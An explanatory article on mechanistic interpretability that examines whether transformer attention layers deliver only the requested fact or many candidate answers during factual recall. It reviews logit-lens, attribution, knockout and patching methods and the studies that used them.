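# How transformer attention layers represent factual relations and candidate answers

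## What would it mean for attention to gather all the answers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on this task teaches the network many facts. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", even models that are small by current standards continue with "Italy". Researchers call this factual recall and split each fact into three parts: a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an answer (Italy). The model has to produce the answer from the subject and relation in the prompt.

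Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one word of the prompt to another. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each word separately. To complete the Colosseum prompt, attention has to bring the subject and the relation together at the final word, but researchers disagree about what exactly it delivers there. It may deliver Italy and little else, or it may deliver a range of countries or a mix of concepts related to the Colosseum, from which later layers select one. The phrase "attention gathers all the answers" fits several of these possibilities, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

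### The Colosseum prompt, layer by layer

The example comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), whose experiments mainly use Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the vector at this stage as effectively a context-free definition. The "of" at the end of the Colosseum prompt has the same vector as any other "of", apart from a marker of its position.

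From there each token position keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The name and the picture come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

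$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $i$ is the token position, $l$ the layer, $a$ the output of the attention layer and $m$ the output of the MLP. Since the rule only ever adds, whatever one layer puts into the stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and $a$ is the sum of their outputs. Take one head at the last token, "of", which is the position from which the model predicts the next token (the prediction position). The head computes a query vector from the stream at "of" and a key vector from the stream at every position up to and including "of". The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights sum to one. Each position also has a value vector, a compressed copy of its stream. The head averages the value vectors by weight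 and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream at "of". In the notation of Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, head $h$ contributes

$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h} \sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\, V_h(j)$$

at target position $t$, where $j$ runs over the source positions, $V_h(j)$ is the value vector and $W_{O,h}$ the head's output matrix. Because this is a plain sum over $j$, one can split a head's output into the part that came from "Colosseum" and the part that came from "country".

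The MLP has a different shape. Geva and colleagues give it as

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_F\, \sigma\big(W_I (a_i^{(l)} + x_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Every vector in that formula carries the same index $i$. The MLP at "of" therefore works on the stream at "of" and on nothing else, while the attention formula has a second index, $j$, that ranges over other tokens. This is the whole reason why only attention can move information between positions. (GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, differs in a detail: its MLP takes $x$ without the $a$ of the same layer, so an MLP can use what attention has fetched only from the next layer on.) A transformer without attention would have to predict the next token from "of" alone, and it would make much the same prediction for the Colosseum as for Machu Picchu.

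Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the stream at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the words "is in the country of" that follow it. It is therefore useful for that vector to hold many facts about the Colosseum, since any of them might be needed later. Information can also travel indirectly. The stream at "country" comes after "Colosseum" and may already contain information fetched from it, so a head that attends only to "country" can still pick up traces of the subject.

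After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the final vector is a sum of head outputs, MLP outputs and the original embedding. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. A normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the vector, but researchers usually treat that scale as a constant when they split a logit into these terms.

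So "attention writes Egypt" can be defined to mean that the attention terms add a positive amount to Egypt's logit. Egypt is then a candidate answer, whether or not the model outputs it. This way of reading components is called direct logit attribution, and its weaknesses need separate treatment.

### Three sets of words

To choose which tokens to examine, Chughtai and colleagues define two sets for each prompt. The relation set, R, contains every answer that the relation has for some subject. For "is in the country of", R contains all countries. The subject set, S, contains everything related to the subject under some relation, so for the Colosseum it includes Rome and "ancient" as well as Italy. The correct answer, here Italy, is in both sets.

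Questions with more than one correct answer require a third set, the valid-answer set V, which contains the answers that are correct for the given subject and relation together. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies prompts that ask a model to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

| Prompt | R | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy, Egypt, Albania and all other countries | Italy, Rome, ancient, ruins | Italy |
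| Kobe Bryant plays the sport of | basketball, tennis, golf, football | basketball, NBA, Lakers, USA | basketball |
| A city in France is | Paris, Lyon, Berlin, Seattle and all other cities | Paris, Lyon, French, Europe | Paris, Lyon, Marseille and all other French cities |

V always lies inside the overlap of R and S, but the overlap can also contain wrong answers. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked in France. For the prompt "Marie Curie was born in the country of", France is in R because it is a country and in S because it is associated with Curie, but it is the wrong answer. A model that raised everything in R and everything in S would have trouble with such cases.

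Chughtai and colleagues built their dataset of 106 prompts over ten relations so that V would have a single member. They left out prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which "Paris" and "France" both complete correctly. This was sensible for their purpose, but their results are therefore evidence about R and S and cannot establish what happens when several answers are correct.

In their ranking of Pythia-2.8b's final logits for the Colosseum prompt, Italy is at rank 0 (the top), Albania at 1, Rome at 2, Egypt at 13, Greece at 15, "ancient" at 33 and "ruins" at 97. These are all high ranks in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and the words come from both of the researchers' lists. But the logits are those of the whole model, so the ranking cannot show whether attention or the MLPs put Albania so high. The tokens at ranks 3 to 12 are also on neither list, so a high rank is only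 weak evidence that the model treats a word as a possible answer.

### Four claims in one phrase

With the sets in hand, "attention gathers all the answers" comes apart into four claims about what attention adds at the prediction position:

1. It writes only the requested answer. Italy rises; Spain and Rome do not.
2. It writes many members of R. Italy rises, and so do Spain, Egypt and Albania.
3. It writes many members of S. Italy rises, and so do Rome and "ancient".
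4. It writes all members of V, that is, every correct answer.

For the Colosseum, "the requested answer" and "every correct answer" refer to the same word, because V contains only Italy. If attention writes only Italy, claims 1 and 4 are both true. If attention also raises Spain and Egypt, claim 1 fails but claim 4 still holds, since it requires only that Italy rise. A single-answer prompt can't show attention writing one correct answer and leaving out another. That requires a prompt with several correct answers, such as "A city in France is". If attention raises only Paris, and the model then says "Paris", claim 1 holds and claim 4 fails.

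Claims 2, 3 and 4 can all be true at once. Heads add to the stream independently, so one head may raise countries while another raises facts about the Colosseum. It therefore matters whether a result concerns a single head, a layer or the sum of all attention layers. Claim 4 would be true even if a head raised every city in the world, since that would include every French city. The interesting version of claim 4 is that attention raises the French cities more than Berlin and Seattle.

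Each claim needs its own test. Claim 1 has two parts, that the requested answer rises and that the other answers do not. Geva and colleagues count an "extraction event" when the top token of an attention layer's update matches the model's eventual answer. This is a demanding test of the first part, but it doesn't test the second. If the eventual answer is Italy, an update that ranks Italy first, Spain second and Greece third counts just as much as one that promotes only Italy.

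One can test claim 2 by measuring how much attention raises the wrong countries, then changing the subject while keeping the relation. If attention raises Spain and Egypt by the same amount for the Colosseum and for Machu Picchu, the increase comes from the relation. For claim 3, one keeps the subject and changes the relation. If attention still raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", it is writing facts about Jordan that are irrelevant to the relation in the prompt.

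A theoretical result further complicates claim 3. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) construct a one-layer transformer in which each subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for its answer under each relation. An MLP then picks out the block for the relation in the prompt. In such a network, the vector for the Colosseum would hold Italy, Rome and the rest, and claim 3 would be true of the information that attention delivers. But the blocks could be in a code that only the MLP can decode, in which case no logit need rise until the MLP has run. Failing to find Rome among the raised logits therefore does not refute claim 3 in this broader sense. Interventions can help, such as attention knockout, which blocks attention between two positions to show what the later layers lose.

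Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers that can tell from the outputs of attention heads which relation a text expresses. This doesn't show that the outputs contain the candidate answers, since a head's output could indicate that a text is about countries without containing a list of countries.

### What to compare a raised logit with

If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Egypt", we can't tell from that number alone whether the head makes "Egypt" more likely. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a head that added 2 to every token's logit would change no probabilities. Chughtai and colleagues therefore use mean-centred logits, which they get by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

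Country names may also rise because they are common words, which transformers favour for reasons unrelated to the question. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces part of this preference in BERT and GPT-2 to a single bias parameter near the output, which raises the probability of frequent words and lowers that of rare ones. The preference is strong in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues decoded a prediction from each layer of Pythia-6.9B and found that the ten most common tokens supplied more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, compared with about a third of the final ones. The decoding method can also introduce bias. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the simplest method, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate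 vector, systematically favours some vocabulary items over others. Chughtai and colleagues also report that heads with several functions generally write common attributes more strongly than rare ones. Comparing "Egypt" with unrelated words of similar frequency would control for these effects. If those words rise too, the head has not singled out countries.

Type words such as "country" and "nation" need a separate control. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe relation heads in GPT-2 that attend to the relation tokens and produce "relation-related tokens", which guide later components. Such a head might write a general idea of a country, and the scores for individual country names could then rise a little simply because their vectors overlap with that idea. If the score for "country" rises far more than the score for any country's name,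 the head is probably better described as writing a category than as writing many answers.

The most important comparison is with wrong answers of the right type, but it is also the easiest to misuse. Interpretability research often measures the difference between two logits, such as Italy minus Spain, which isolates the choice among countries and removes everything that countries have in common. If a head adds 3 to both logits, the difference doesn't change and the head appears to do nothing, though it may be a large part of why the answer is a country at all. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where scoring Mary minus John leaves out how the model arrives at a name. Testing claim 2 therefore requires reporting the wrong answers' logits as well as the difference.

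### Why "many" does not establish "all"

Even with good controls, most measurements show at best that attention gathers many of the answers. When Chughtai and colleagues plot how strongly a head writes wrong countries, they average the five wrong countries with the largest effects. Suppose a head adds 2 to the scores of five countries and nothing to the other 190 or so. The average over the top five is 2, but the average over all countries is about 0.05. The plot is fair evidence that the head raises several wrong answers, but the head could still have no effect on nearly all of them. Averaging over the whole set would not be enough either, because a few large values can raise the mean. The head gathers all the answers only if even the lowest-scoring one beats the controls.

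The same caution applies to V. Yan and Jia write that MLPs promote "all possible answers", but they track only the three answers that the model goes on to list. For China, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lists Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the experiment does not measure equally valid answers such as Chengdu and Wuhan. The selection also favours a positive result, since the model's next three answers are the ones most likely to have raised logits.

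A proper test of claim 4 would need a list of V that does not depend on the model's output in that one reply. The list should probably leave out cities the model has never learned, because attention cannot gather what the network does not contain. Tokenisation is also a problem, because researchers usually measure only the first token of an answer, and San Francisco, San Diego and San Antonio may all begin with the same one. A rise in "San" could therefore mean one candidate city or several.

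## How can one read what attention writes at the prediction position?

An attention head's output is a vector, a list of numbers with no labels such as "Italy". Researchers interpret it either by converting it into scores for words or by changing it and observing the effect on the model's answer. The two methods often give different results, so it matters which one a study used.

### Converting vectors into scores

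The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest conversion. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(x_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $t$ is the prediction position and Norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result ranks the whole vocabulary as if the model had to answer at once. If Italy, Spain and Egypt all rank near the top after layer 20, the model seems to be heading for a country. But like a ranking of the final logits, this one cannot show whether attention or the MLPs put Egypt there. Nor does it show what happens next. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and information on which the model relies may never rank high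 at all.

The lens is also less reliable at early layers, because it assumes that each layer arranges information in the format the output step expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this assumption the lens's critical limitation. The tuned lens adds a small learned correction for each layer, trained to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Gupta and colleagues explain that this makes early readings more faithful. It may also bias them towards the final answer, since the correction learns to predict that answer.

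Neither lens finds everything that steers an answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged the final-token vectors from prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average from prompts without them, and added the difference to new prompts. Adding some of these differences produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, even though the differences themselves decoded to incoherent words. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked (by a lenient threshold of 10% accuracy) although the logit lens almost never found the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. Part of that gap may exist because the unsteered model wasn't performing the task. But in Llama and Gemma, the logit lens readings on these tasks hardly changed after steering succeeded.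 That makes it more plausible that attention, too, can write an answer in a form that doesn't raise any country's score, as in the network that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed.

### Splitting a score by component and by source

Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to what a single component adds. If the component's output is the vector $C$, its contribution to the logit of token $v$ is

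$$c(v) = \frac{u_v \cdot C}{\sigma}$$

$u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $v$, with the fixed weights of the normalisation step multiplied in, and $\sigma$ is the number that step divides the full stream by. For a whole attention layer, $C$ is $a_t^{(l)}$, and for one head it is $\Delta_h(t)$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, and Yan and Jia take $\sigma$ from the complete run. If they divided each output by its own size instead, a small output would look as strong as a large one, and the contributions would no longer add up to the final logit.

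Still, $\sigma$ varies a little from prompt to prompt. If a head adds 0.6 to Egypt for the Colosseum and 0.55 for Machu Picchu, it may have written the same vector both times. Small differences between subjects are therefore poor evidence that a head adapts its candidates to the subject.

Since a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, its contribution splits in the same way. The part that comes from position $j$ is

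$$c_{h,j}(v) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\; u_v \cdot \big(W_{O,h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)\big)$$

A head's output is a sum of terms, and each term can be passed through the unembedding separately. Chughtai and colleagues introduced this split to separate the subject's contribution to the head's output from the relation's.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a head at "of" puts 0.7 of its attention on the subject and 0.3 on the relation. If it put all its attention on the subject, it would add 3 to Italy's logit, 0.5 to Spain's and −1 to Egypt's. If it put all its attention on the relation, it would add 2 to each of the three logits.

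| Invented example | Italy | Spain | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 0.7 × 3 = 2.10 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.7 × (−1) = −0.70 |
| From the relation | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 |
| Whole head | 2.70 | 0.95 | −0.10 |

The split shows that the relation tokens raise all three countries equally, but the subject tokens offset this for Egypt, so the head does not appear to promote Egypt in the bottom row. The attention weights would also be misleading, because the head attends mostly to the subject while most of Spain's rise comes from the relation.

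Real heads are less tidy. On the Colosseum prompt, head 22 in layer 23 of Pythia-2.8b adds 0.960 to "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.304 from the relation tokens. After "Italy", the relation tokens most raise forms of "Italian" and "Rome" rather than other countries. Information about the Colosseum had evidently reached the relation tokens, "is in the country of", before this head read from them.

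Token Lens, from Yan and Jia, adds up the split over all the heads in a layer. One chooses a set of tokens $J$, such as the subject, and computes

$$T^{(l)}_J(v) = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \in J} c_{h,j}(v)$$

This gives one number per layer instead of dozens, but it can hide candidates. If a second head in the example lowered Egypt's score by 0.6 by attending to the relation tokens, Token Lens would show zero for Egypt from those tokens, hiding the first head's contribution. The readings are also hard to interpret when $J$ is the last token, because the residual stream there already contains information that earlier layers moved from other positions.

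Large-scale cancellation seems to be normal. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, summed the signed contributions to the predicted token in eighteen models and found that those against the token had a median total of seven times the net contribution. A study that lists only the heads that raise the logit for Egypt could therefore report a large effect that the rest of the network almost entirely cancels. Chughtai and colleagues left out several suppressive components when calculating each mechanism's contribution to the final logit, so their percentages are shares of the push towards the answer, not of the net result.

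Each of these scores is for a single token, so they cannot separate answers that share a first token, such as San Francisco and San Diego. Geva and colleagues accept "Wash" as the prediction for "Washington". This does little harm when testing only whether the model answers correctly, but it could distort a count of candidates. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics problem whose answer was 49. The wrong guesses 420 and 406 also began with the token "4", so a high score for "4" was weak evidence for 49. Chughtai and colleagues mostly used answers that can be identified by their first token, which made their dataset smaller.

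Some of what attention writes does not correspond to a word. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) train a second model to generate inputs that would produce nearly the same vector, then look for what those inputs have in common. If each input is about a different Italian building, the vector encodes something like "Italian building". The method does not rely on the vocabulary, but its results on factual recall are preliminary.

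### Changing the computation

In attention knockout, Geva and colleagues block a position by replacing its match score before softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s_h(t,j) \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

One experiment blocked attention from the last token to the subject by setting its weight to zero, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking it in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The last token therefore needs something from the subject, but the experiment can't show what. The probability would fall whether attention had been carrying the answer "Italy", a dozen facts about the Colosseum or only its name.

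Blocking the subject in this way shifts its share of the attention to other positions. In the invented example, the relation's weight would grow from 0.3 to 1, and its contribution to Egypt from 0.6 to 2. The head would then appear to write a strong list of candidate countries, although the intact head writes that list only weakly. Yan and Jia avoid this by setting the subject's weight to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged. Researchers also disagree about which tokens count as the relation. Geva and colleagues include everything outside the subject except the last token, while *Paths Not Taken* (2025) includes only the words that express the relation.

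Blocking attention can also come too late, after "country" has already picked up information from "Colosseum". Geva and colleagues block a range of layers partly for this reason, but that only reduces the problem. Chughtai and colleagues found a clear example in Pythia-6.9b, where one head attended only to the words "plays the sport of", yet favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head wrote the same set of sports for every player. Without this second experiment, one might have concluded that the model looks up the player's sport from the relation alone.

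Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. For example, one can run the model on the Machu Picchu prompt, store what an attention layer writes at the last token, and insert it during the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Peru", the layer's output carried something specific to the subject. When the replacement comes from an unrelated text, researchers call the procedure resample ablation. They can also insert zeros, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, advise against it because zeros disturb the size of the residual stream more than a realistic replacement does.

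The measured importance of a component depends on what else one has already patched. In a small transformer that Huang and colleagues trained to count letters, one head passes the count to another. When they patched the sending head first, it accounted for the whole effect and the receiving head for almost none. When they patched the receiving head first, it accounted for the whole effect. Patching order could likewise change which of two attention layers appears important when one passes a candidate answer to the other.

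Direct-path ablation removes only a component's direct contribution to the final logits, so all later components still receive its original output. Chughtai and colleagues chose it because later components often compensate for ordinary ablations. On prompts that ask which country a landmark is in, Pythia-2.8b had an average loss of 0.51, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Cutting the direct path of heads that draw mainly on the relation tokens raised the loss by 710%, to about 4.1, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 60% to under 2%.

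This result is less independent of direct logit attribution than it looks. McGrath and colleagues show that, with $\sigma$ held fixed, cutting a component's direct path changes a logit by almost exactly the amount attributed to that component. The ablation usefully converts that amount into lost probability, but it would repeat any error in the attribution.

### When the two approaches disagree

A component can have a large direct effect on an answer and yet hardly matter when one removes it. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit. After ablation the logit falls by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They call this self-repair and define it as

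$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

McGrath and colleagues had earlier named this compensation the Hydra effect. They ablated each layer in turn in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from other attention layers. For example, ablating attention layer 18 in one case made layer 20 contribute more. Another part came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less.

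Normalisation also contributes. Taking out a head usually shrinks the stream, so the final step divides by a smaller number and magnifies every remaining logit. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

In an invented example, Italy has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term restores 0.3, and Italy's logit falls by only 0.21. The same 2% would raise Spain's logit from 12 to 12.24 even if the head had contributed nothing to it. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalisation alone makes up around 30% of a head's direct effect.

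If Egypt's logit barely moves when a head is ablated, the head may still have promoted Egypt, and if the logit rises, the head need not have suppressed it. It is unclear how much either happens in practice. McGrath and colleagues tracked only the model's most likely token, and Rushing and Nanda only the correct one, so neither study shows whether rejected candidates recover in the same way. Self-repair also varies so much between tokens that an average would be a poor correction for a single prompt.

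A high attribution score can also be an artefact. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which one early head writes a vector that later heads mostly erase, perhaps to free space in the stream. The share of the written vector $b$ that remained in the stream $a$, computed as $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, stayed near 1 at first and fell to 0.12 after the third attention layer. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution gave the early head a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed much the same when they fed the head random text, because the head's usual output overlaps with the direction for "bottom". The scores of other high-scoring heads changed sharply under the same test.

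This is one head in one small model, but the check is worth applying to candidate answers, varying what the prompt asks for rather than its subject. A head that raises every country whenever the prompt asks for a country should give Egypt similar scores for the Colosseum and Machu Picchu, so a constant score across subjects isn't suspicious. If Egypt's score is just as high when the prompt asks for a sport, the score is probably an artefact.

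The opposite mismatch, a large total effect with almost no direct effect, is at least as important. McGrath and colleagues found it in early layers, where it arose because later layers built on what the early ones wrote. The same could happen at the prediction position. If attention wrote only "Colosseum" there and an MLP turned it into "Italy", direct logit attribution would attribute the answer to the MLP. Yet patching in the attention output from a prompt about Machu Picchu would change the answer to Peru. Reading the middle of such a chain through the unembedding can miss the chain altogether. When Oskin tested how well one mid-layer component's output accounted for the input to another, the unembedding gave a correlation of −0.02, while a reading in the receiving layer's own terms gave 0.28.

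Yan and Jia combine the two approaches to address this. They block attention to chosen tokens, decode each MLP's output with and without the block, and subtract. If the MLP's output gives Paris a higher score when attention to "France" is intact, the MLP was using information that attention moved from "France" to promote Paris. Compensation can still make the result ambiguous. When they blocked the last token's attention to itself, the MLPs in the final layers raised the scores of all the answers more than before. Taken literally, this would mean that the MLPs normally use the last token to suppress the answers. Yan and Jia suggest instead that the MLPs were compensating for a missing signal, and subtraction alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

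## Does attention extract just the requested fact?

Geva and colleagues argue that attention usually extracts just the requested fact. They propose that a model recalls a fact in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many associated facts to the vector at the subject's last token, which the researchers call subject enrichment. Attention then carries the relation to the prediction position. Finally, attention in higher layers uses the relation to query the enriched subject and extract the matching answer. For "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" would hold many facts about the company, and attention would extract only "Apple".

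The experiments testing this account used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. They included only prompts that the model completed correctly: 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

### The relation arrives before the subject

The evidence for the order of the steps comes from attention knockout. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the relation tokens caused a drop of 35–45%, which peaked in earlier layers than the drop of up to 60% from blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers.

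Part of the 60% has little to do with the subject. GPT-style models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and many of these prompts begin with the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the rest of the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. The peaks stayed in the same order, so this correction changes the size of the effect more than the explanation for it.

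They also blocked all the subject tokens but one. The answer's probability typically fell by 50–100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the prediction usually survived when that token was the one left visible. This makes sense because it is the only subject token whose vector can draw on the whole name.

*Paths Not Taken* found a similar sequence in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. For a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", the logit lens should first show "religion" at the last position and then "Buddhism". At layer 16, the relation word was the top token for 43.3% of English prompts. The share with the correct answer on top rose from layer 15 and peaked at layer 21, so the two stages overlap. The logit lens cannot show whether attention or an MLP supplied the answer.

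### What enrichment adds to the subject

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues decode the vector at the subject's last token and take the 50 highest-scoring tokens, $T$. They compare these with a list $A_s$ of words associated with subject $s$:

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

The list contains about 1,100 tokens per subject, taken from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject by name, with common words and very short tokens removed. The attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark.

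Most of these associations come from the early MLPs. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero reduced the attributes rate in GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The average of a subject's initial token vectors had an attributes rate of only 4.1% in the same model, so the associations were mostly absent from the subject's words themselves.

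A rate of 50% doesn't mean that the vector holds 25 facts, though, because a word counts if it appears anywhere in the retrieved paragraphs, and some of the decoded words are very general. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also "government", Thailand and Bangkok. The drop after removing MLPs is better evidence than the rate itself, because the same broad list of accepted words is used before and after.

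### How often attention puts the answer first

The extraction rate is the share of prompts $Q$ with an extraction event in at least one layer, meaning that the layer's update ranks the model's final answer first:

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}\Big[\text{for some } l,\ \arg\max_v \big(W_U\, a_t^{(l)}\big)_v = t^*_q\Big]$$

where $t^*_q$ is the token that the model finally predicts. For MLPs, $m_t^{(l)}$ replaces $a_t^{(l)}$. Geva and colleagues measured the rate with the model intact and with parts of the prompt hidden from the last token.

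| Updates measured | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, only the subject's last token and the prompt's last token visible | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention ranked the answer first about twice as often as the MLPs did, though its rate was much lower without access to the subject. With the subject blocked, at least one attention layer still ranked the answer first for about 30% of prompts. The relation tokens may already have picked up information about the subject, or the relation alone may have made the answer easy to guess.

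Attention moves the requested answer past many other tokens in the subject's vector rather than simply copying the top one. Across extraction events, the answer's average rank was 999.5 in the subject's vector and 1 in the attention output. A few very low placements could inflate the 999.5 average, and a rank of 1,000 is still in the top 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary. Even so, the answer must often be missing from the 50 tokens that determine the attributes rate, so a subject vector can contain many associations without the relevant one being prominent.

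Extraction also depends on enrichment of the subject's vector. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers an early, unenriched version of that vector, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The rate fell less with early versions of the other tokens' vectors, which suggests that the relation needs less processing. Most of that processing happens in the first layer. The extraction rate was 0.05 with raw embeddings at the non-subject positions and 0.59 with vectors from after the first layer.

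### Heads that store the answer

Some attention heads appear to store facts in their own weights. When a head attends to a token, its value and output matrices determine what it writes, so passing the token's embedding through these matrices and decoding the result shows which words the head would promote. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

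A head's top words rarely include only one answer. One head maps "iPod" to Apple, but also to Macintosh, Mac and MacBook. Another links the theologian Philippus van Limborch to Amsterdam through the word "van", which it also maps to Dutch, Netherlands and Holland. That head seems to have learned what goes with Dutch names rather than a fact about van Limborch. A head passes the top-ten test if the answer is among its ten top words, even if it also writes several others.

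In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) showed that such mappings matter to the model's answers. They scored each head by how many known pairs, such as France and Paris, appeared among its strongest mappings. Removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to 0.00 but hardly changed its accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads left its accuracy on capitals at 0.95. Accuracy often dropped less in Llama-3.1 models.

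Their other experiment gives less support to the idea that attention extracts only what the prompt requests. They gave models texts such as "This is a document about England", which don't ask for a capital. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's country-to-capital score still correlated at 0.85 with how often its output promoted the capital. They measured this at the country's own token, so it doesn't show that the capital would reach the prediction position when the prompt asks an unrelated question. But if these heads write the capital whenever they attend to a country, the requested relation must affect which fact is extracted in some other way, perhaps by influencing which heads attend to the subject.

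### What the extraction rate misses

The extraction rate ignores the tokens ranked just below the top one. It also counts a prompt as a success if at least one attention layer ranks the answer first, even if another layer ranks a different token, such as Spain, first. On average, 2.15 of GPT-2 XL's 48 attention layers ranked the answer first.

31.8% of the GPT-2 XL prompts had no attention event, although the model answered them all correctly. Attention may have ranked the answer second each time, or it may have passed on only the subject, which an MLP then converted into the answer.

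A layer may rank the answer first even if none of its heads selected it. Huang and colleagues examined 25 upper-layer heads in GPT-2 XL and found that those reading from the subject tended to carry its main attribute, regardless of the relation in the prompt. For "LGA 775 is created by", which refers to a type of processor socket, they suggest that some heads promote "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", while others promote "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". "Intel" would then rank first when the heads' outputs are added, because both groups promote it. Geva and colleagues decoded whole layers rather than individual heads, so their result fits this explanation as well as their own. Huang and colleagues caution that heads they did not examine may extract different attributes depending on the relation.

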